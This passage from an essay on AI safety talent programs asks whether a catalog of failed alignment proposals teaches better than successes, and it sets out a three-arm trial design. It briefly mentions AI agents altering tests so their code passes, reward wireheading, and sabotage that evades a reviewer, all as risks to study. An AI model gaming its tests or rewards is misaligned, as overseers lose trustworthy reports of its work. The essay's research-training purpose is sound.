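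Job placement figures can overstate a course's effect, even though they look more objective. Six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the summer course, but ARENA notes that all six had their offers before it began. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months. Its study of people who took its 2022 alignment course is more informative. About 123 of them were working roughly full-time on AI safety by the time of the study, up from 18 at the start of the course, but BlueDot estimated that only 20 were doing so because of the course.

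In one survey of MATS alumni, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of the alumni had replied. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skills. Respondents mentioned a stronger résumé, professional connections or a mentor's reference 75 times in total, although the same person could have mentioned more than one of these. A trainee can therefore get a job through MATS for reasons that have little to do with how it teaches.

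Of these measures, graded work comes closest to showing research ability. MATS reports that alumni graded the fellows' research plans in the winter of 2023–24, with a median score of 76 out of 100. Mentors also rated their fellows' research. Scores like these could show whether trainees write better plans after studying failures, but only if some trainees studied failures and comparable trainees studied something else.

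None of the published results compares teaching from mistakes with teaching from successes. Each program gives its trainees a combination of teaching, contacts and practice, and reports how they fared afterward. Selection also makes the outcomes hard to interpret. ARENA's summer course and MATS's summer program each had room for roughly one applicant in twenty, and the people admitted might have done well anyway. A program could therefore replace all its successful examples with failures and still report excellent placements.

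### Treating every counterexample as fatal

The main objection in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* is that the exercise can push people into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Each speculative danger rules out another simple method, until only strange and complicated ones remain. For example, an AI trained on rewards might learn to manipulate the rewards, which researchers call wireheading. The critic thought people too often concluded from this possibility that ordinary reward training can't work, instead of asking which training conditions would cause wireheading.

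Demski had already warned that newcomers who read a lot of alignment research can come away thinking experts are confident such systems will wirehead, when the experts' point is that rewards alone can't rule it out. A catalog could easily cause the same confusion, because a counterexample and a prediction look alike in a short note.

Demski replied to the critic that the builder can always answer an objection. If the objection rests on something testable, the builder can respond by testing it. The critic largely accepted this and said the complaint was about how people tend to play the game, not the ideal version. They still disagreed about how much a test can settle. Demski doubts that experiments on today's models reveal much about far more capable ones.

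The reply works well for two experienced players, but a novice often plays both parts. In the newcomers' version, the exercise is complete when trainees can't fix a plan or find anyone else who can, and they then start again with a new idea. Ending on an unanswered counterexample could teach them to abandon plans that would partly work despite it, as Harris and colleagues' plan did.

Scoring can correct some of this bias. Nate Soares has proposed a game in which one player describes how a trained AI would go wrong, and the other describes training data that would have prevented it. A player who has to rely on far-fetched assumptions loses. Trainees would have to judge both whether a counterexample is possible and how much it assumes.

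### Who gets credit for breaking a plan

Careful breaking is also scarce. Solving alignment would make someone famous, but finding a flaw in a colleague's plan may only annoy the colleague. People also think most plans are easy to break, so finding a flaw doesn't prove much talent. Researchers can be tempted to say "that won't work" and move on, which leaves no explanation for a catalog to include.

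The evidence for this is anecdotal. A writer on LessWrong offered $1,000 to anyone who could change the writer's mind. Nobody accepted, and the writer came to suspect that criticism brings too little status. But the offer appeared only on a profile page, and another member who discussed it with the writer hadn't seen it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, is well known for attacking other people's alignment plans, and computer security companies pay bounties and publish rankings for finding flaws. The latent knowledge contest also accepted new counterexamples as part of an entry. So the shortage may come more from how the field rewards people than from a lack of interest in criticism.

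### Learning by finishing projects

Other programs focus on completed research. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, says it is "built for research output". In its course starting in January 2027, teams of three or four will take a project from a research question to a submitted paper. BlueDot Impact's *SWE AI safety project guide* recommends a smaller project for software engineers, in which they reproduce one interesting finding from a paper and add a small change.

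The argument for projects is that experiments can surprise people in ways that imagined objections can't. In the invented round, the breaker and builder could argue about whether the reviewer would miss a new kind of sabotage, or they could train a saboteur and count how often the reviewer misses it. Trainees can do much more of this now than when Christiano described his method, because they can practice on auditing games. Even then, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that there would be no more big theoretical insights and that only empirical work would matter.

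Projects also have weaknesses. A team can finish a sound paper on a problem that turns out not to matter, which is the mistake Wentworth's tree was meant to prevent. Trainees who reproduce published findings see mostly ideas that worked, because researchers rarely write up the ones that didn't. Projects can also be worth doing for reasons other than learning. At the end of the 2023–24 winter program, more than 60% of MATS fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, so they had good reason to want a paper regardless of what they learned from it.

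AI tools make finishing a project a weaker sign of skill. McDougall now generally recommends that trainees use language models to get through ARENA's material faster, but warns that AI agents that keep revising their work may alter the tests so that their code passes. A trainee could publish such a result without noticing, so McDougall included exercises on how experiments fail. This risk suggests that trainees who learn through projects need practice at breaking their own results before publishing them.

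## How a training program could use and test a catalog of failed proposals

A program that wants a catalog has to decide what to put in each entry, how trainees should use the catalog and how to test whether it helps. Controlled trials can guide some of these choices, but others rest on analogy or on judgment alone. In the tables below, "trials" means experiments in other subjects, and "analogy" means related research that didn't test the choice itself.

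### What goes into an entry

| Field | What to write | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal at its strongest | The version its best defender would give, and why it looks promising | Judgment |
| Assumption that fails | The claim that the plan depends on and that may be false | Trials: medical students learned more from explained errors than from errors with only a verdict |
| Counterexample | A specific case that the reader can check | Trials, as part of that explanation |
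| Attempted repairs | What people tried next, and where it falls short | Judgment |
| Nearest approach that avoids the flaw | A success if one exists, or else a plan that survives this objection, with its costs | Analogy with experiments that paired wrong and right examples |
| Who disputes the verdict | Replies to the objection, and the conditions under which it applies | Judgment |
| Date of last review | The date, and what would make the entry out of date | Judgment |

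Here is a complete entry for weak-to-strong generalization, a plan in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The objection and the facts about the method come from Dung and Mai, but the fraud example is invented.

> **Proposal at its strongest.** People can't check everything a very capable AI does, but they can train one slightly more capable than they are. That model then trains a slightly stronger one, and so on. A strong model can learn to do better than its supervisor, as Burns and colleagues found in 2023 on some tasks, though not all. The method uses ordinary training, so it costs little extra.
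>
> **Assumption that fails.** No model is far more capable than its supervisor. A strong model seems to learn from simple patterns in cases that its supervisor also understands, so the method needs some of those cases.
>
> **Counterexample.** A supervisor that can trace money through three companies trains a stronger model to detect fraud. When a fraud runs through four companies, something usually looks wrong in the first three, so the supervisor flags 80 frauds out of 100. The stronger model may learn what those 80 have in common and flag the other 20 too. Then a sudden advance produces a model that can trace money through 30 companies. Frauds that run through 30 companies look normal in any three of them, so the supervisor labels all 100 honest. The new model has no correctly labelled fraud to learn from, and training penalizes it for every fraud it reports.
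>
> **Attempted repairs.** Burns and colleagues got better results with a chain of intermediate models, but this helps only if someone can build them. After the invention of a new training method, even the weakest new model might be far ahead of the old supervisor. Burns and colleagues also encouraged the strong model to stick to its own predictions. In the fraud case, that would mean relying on a model that nobody has managed to supervise.
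>
> **Nearest approach that avoids the flaw.** In iterated amplification, a stronger AI learns from tasks that a person has split up for weaker AIs. Its abilities come from supervised work, so they shouldn't suddenly outrun the supervision. But having a person divide up every task is expensive, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained this way.
>
> **Who disputes the verdict.** Anyone who expects gradual progress can reject it, because the objection depends on a jump. Dung and Mai list a jump only as a condition in which the method might fail.
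>
> **Last reviewed.** December 2026. This entry should be reviewed again if someone measures how large a gap the method can tolerate.

The entry covers one flaw, although Dung and Mai mark the method as vulnerable to six of the seven conditions they consider. A beginner would struggle with six objections at once, so the others should have their own entries. Dung and Mai's table marks the same weakness for training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. An editor could use the table as an index and link those three entries to this one.

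Writing good notes takes senior researchers' time. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) finds that the field attracts many junior researchers but lacks experienced people to mentor them. A catalog could save mentors some time if its notes cover objections they would otherwise explain to every newcomer. Trainees could write the first drafts, leaving a senior researcher to check the assumption and the counterexample.

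### A one-hour session

| Step | Minutes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the problem | 20 | Trials, mostly with students in sixth grade or above |
| Study a failure and a success without labels | 10 | Trials of mixed examples, with inconsistent results |
| Explain the difference | 5 | Analogy with tutoring and self-explanation |
| Read the annotation | 10 | Trials of explained errors |
| Repair the proposal | 15 | Judgment |
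| Return to the flaw four to eight weeks later | 15 | Analogy with memory experiments in which corrected errors came back |

For the entry above, trainees start with the problem of training a model to find frauds too complicated for its supervisor. Each trainee sketches at least two solutions before seeing any examples, to reduce fixation on those examples.

They then read two short descriptions of weak-to-strong training. In one, the supervisor flags 80 out of 100 frauds, and in the other it flags none. The descriptions are otherwise the same, which makes the failure a near miss. Each trainee writes two or three sentences about which version is more likely to work and why. The exercise has a time limit because longer written exercises more than doubled medical students' study time without raising their scores.

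After reading the entry, trainees compare it with their own explanation and try to repair the plan. The teacher checks whether each repair removes the assumption or only hides it. Adding a second supervisor, for example, doesn't remove the assumption if that supervisor can also trace money through only three companies. A later trial could test this step separately, as Dickey and colleagues recommend.

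Weeks later, trainees judge a plan they haven't studied, without being told which entry it resembles. Debate would be a good choice. Dung and Mai argue that a human judge might eventually be unable to follow the debaters, much as a gorilla couldn't judge a debate between people. A trainee with a very good answer would also notice that gradual progress protects weak-to-strong training, because each new supervisor is stronger than the last, but doesn't protect debate if the judge is always human.

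### Beginners and experienced researchers

Beginners should have a short lesson on how labels shape a model before they attempt the problem. The teacher can then say which version failed and highlight the sentence that contains the assumption. Beginners can say which assumption a repair would have to remove, instead of repairing the plan themselves. Some trial evidence supports teaching first when the material is complex for the learner, and highlighting errors for people with little prior knowledge. Leaving out the repair is a judgment about how much fits into an hour.

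Experienced machine learning researchers can attempt the problem without a lesson, work without highlighting and open the longer notes only if they want them. Many will already know the plan, so the teacher could ask them to defend it, for example by describing an experiment that would show that the gap between two models is small enough. The case for this version rests mainly on an analogy with the expertise reversal effect.

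Degrees are a poor guide to who needs which version. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 course, 12 had or were pursuing doctorates, but the group's fields included epidemiology and particle physics. Eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. A five-minute quiz on the session's topic would probably sort such a group better.

### A trial with three arms

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison group and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort started. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who barely got in with applicants who barely missed out. That could show whether a program helps its trainees, but not whether failures teach better than successes, because everyone who gets in studies the same material.

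Randomizing the material is also easier than randomizing admission. A commenter from MATS objected to random admission because selecting even slightly weaker fellows could do serious harm when time is short. In a trial of a catalog, the program would choose its trainees as usual and randomize only what they study.

Suppose every trainee attends three one-hour sessions, one on each of the same three problems. In each session, one group studies two annotated failures, another studies two annotated worked successes, and a third studies one of each. The same writers annotate all the examples at similar length. All the trainees attempt the problem first, then explain what they read and finish with the same design task, so the groups differ only in their examples.

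This design needs problems with known successes, which rules out most of the ambitious plans in existing catalogs. Auditing games would work, and so might weak-to-strong training on tasks where researchers can check the answers. The results would apply to unsolved problems only by analogy.

Trainees may also share what they learn. ARENA participants program in pairs, and BlueDot Impact participants discuss the material in small groups. A trial in such programs should assign each pair or group to a single arm, as Dickey and colleagues did at Purdue.

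Everyone takes one test after the last session and another eight weeks later. The 14-week part-time course in TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* is long enough for both tests, but ARENA lasts only five weeks and would have to persuade people to come back for the second. Both tests use proposals written for the trial, so trainees can't have read critiques of them. Writers start with sound proposals for narrow problems and plant a serious flaw in half of them. Supervising the tests would stop trainees from asking a chatbot for the answers.

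### Scoring criticism and invention separately

Suppose two trainees each judge ten flawed proposals and ten sound ones.

| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals rejected | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct judgments | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Rejection rate for flawed proposals minus rate for sound ones | 10 points | 50 points |

If the test counted only missed flaws, A would score better by rejecting nearly everything. The last row also counts false alarms, so it is a better main outcome. A trainee should get credit for rejecting a flawed proposal only if they identify the flaw, since someone can reject a bad proposal for the wrong reason.

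Sometimes a trainee will find a real problem in a proposal that the writers thought was sound. A panel that doesn't know which arm the trainee was in should judge the objection. If it agrees with the trainee, the trial should drop that proposal from everyone's score.

Graders shouldn't know which arm each trainee was in. An answer that mentions an example from the catalog would reveal the arm, so someone else should remove such references before grading. All arms also need the same grading criteria, unlike the two groups at Purdue, whose homework had different criteria.

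Each trainee also writes a one-page proposal for a new problem and lists the other approaches they considered. Experts rate the proposal's soundness, originality and usefulness, again without knowing which arm the trainee was in. The trial should report these ratings separately from the flaw-finding score, because a combined score could hide a loss of originality behind better flaw-finding. Such a loss is a real possibility given the experiments on design fixation.

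### How many people the trial needs

The formula for the smallest effect that an experiment can reliably detect also gives the number of people it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% power) at the 5% threshold, each of two equal arms needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² ≈ 15.7 / g²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The table uses three averages from the meta-analyses.

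| Effect size (g) | What the original studies compared | People per arm | People in three arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | Wrong examples with correct ones or practice | 850 | 2,550 |
| 0.36 | Trying problems before teaching with teaching first | 120 | 360 |
| 0.48 | Worked examples with practice | 70 | 210 |

Only the 0.136 effect comes from a comparison much like that of failures with successes, so a trial planned around the larger effects would probably be too small. Even 0.136 is an uncertain guide. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, warns that meta-analyses almost always include bad studies, and writes of such an average, "You should take it as evidence that there are numbers." A program might do better to decide on the smallest benefit that would change its teaching, and make the trial large enough to detect it.

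Three arms also allow three comparisons, each with its own chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three corrects for this but raises the required sample from 850 to about 1,130. The program could avoid the increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as failures against successes, and treating the other two as exploratory.

Actual cohorts are far smaller than this. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest program so far, with 120 fellows. SPAR (2025), which matches aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects, expected to accept more than 200 people for one round. ARENA's autumn 2025 course had 27 participants, its winter course 29 and its summer course 26. The short bootcamps run by ML4Good (2026) take about 20 people each.

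| Group | People | Smallest effect that three equal arms could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| One ML4Good bootcamp | 20 | 1.53 |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 26 | 1.35 |
| ARENA, three courses together | 82 | 0.76 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 0.63 |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 200 | 0.48 |
| All research fellows in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | 0.14–0.15 |

The last row uses Żurek's estimate of how many people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Even if all of them took part, the trial would fall slightly short of the 2,550 people needed to detect an effect of 0.136.

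BlueDot Impact could come closer on its own. It trained 3,500 people in 2024 and has run monthly courses since 2025, although its totals include governance and biosecurity courses. Three hours of sessions would take a tenth of its 30-hour technical course.

Assigning whole discussion groups would make the trial larger, because people who learn together tend to get similar scores. If groups have m members and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between groups, the number of people needed grows by a factor of

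1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of eight and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.35, so detecting an effect of 0.136 would take about 1,150 people per arm, or 430 groups in total. An analysis that ignored the groups would make chance differences look more convincing than they are. If a fifth of the trainees skipped the delayed test, the program would have to recruit a quarter more people. Even then, the comparison could be biased if one arm lost more of its weaker trainees than another.

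Testing participants before the sessions would reduce the number of people needed. If those scores had a correlation of 0.6 with scores on the final test, adjusting for them would remove about 36% of the unexplained variation. The required sample would fall from 850 people per arm to about 540, before any allowance for groups or dropouts.

### Pooling several programs

Programs could also run a trial together. Each would use the same examples and tests and randomize its own trainees across all three arms. Analysts would compare the arms within each program, then average the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Comparing MATS fellows who studied failures with ARENA participants who studied successes would mostly show how the two programs' trainees differ.

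One round each of MATS, SPAR and ARENA, plus one ML4Good bootcamp, would include about 366 people. Split across three arms, that is 122 per arm, just enough to detect an effect size of 0.36 if everyone took part and finished. The actual number would be lower, because more than 30 of SPAR's roughly 80 projects involved AI policy and some people attend more than one program.

Successive cohorts can add to the sample. MATS (2026) is moving to three fellowships a year, and SPAR increased its spring 2026 round by about 50%. The organizers should decide beforehand when to stop and analyze the results. If they checked after every cohort and stopped at the first significant difference, they would be much more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

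### Having each trainee use every kind of example

In a crossover design, each trainee studies both failures and successes at different times. Comparing each trainee's scores under the two methods removes lasting differences in ability between trainees. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial needs about 420 people in total to detect an effect of 0.136, compared with 1,700 in a trial with two separate arms. To detect an effect of 0.36, the crossover trial needs about 60.

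In the Purdue course, Dickey and colleagues compared each student's scores during the half spent evaluating AI solutions with the same student's scores during the other half. On the ordinary exercises, which were the same for everyone, students who evaluated in the first half scored 3 percentage points higher while evaluating, and those who evaluated in the second half scored 3 points lower. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it probably arose because the later topics were harder. Averaging the two results gives zero, which is correct for exercises that didn't change. A crossover trial therefore needs groups of similar size in both orders, and an analysis that accounts for the order.

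Carryover is harder to fix, because a trainee who learns from failures to look for hidden assumptions will keep doing so while studying successes. The trial could rotate the methods across three kinds of flaw instead of switching methods halfway through.

| Group | Supervisor too weak | Training tests too easy | Useful evidence lost in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failures | Successes | Pairs |
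| 2 | Successes | Pairs | Failures |
| 3 | Pairs | Failures | Successes |

The final test would include unseen proposals with each kind of flaw. If failures teach best, group 1 should do especially well on weak supervisors, group 2 on lost evidence and group 3 on easy tests. But a general improvement in critical thinking would raise a trainee's scores on all three, so the comparison wouldn't detect it. This design also can't show which method produces better new proposals, because everyone has used every method by the time they write one. Testing that would require separate groups that each use only one method.

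A program that only has to choose between two catalogs of similar cost doesn't need a statistically significant result. If failures teach better by 0.136 standard deviations, trainees who study them will average higher about 73% of the time with 40 people per group, and 85% of the time with 120. Choosing the catalog whose group scores higher is better than guessing, and publishing the result either way lets other programs combine it with their own.
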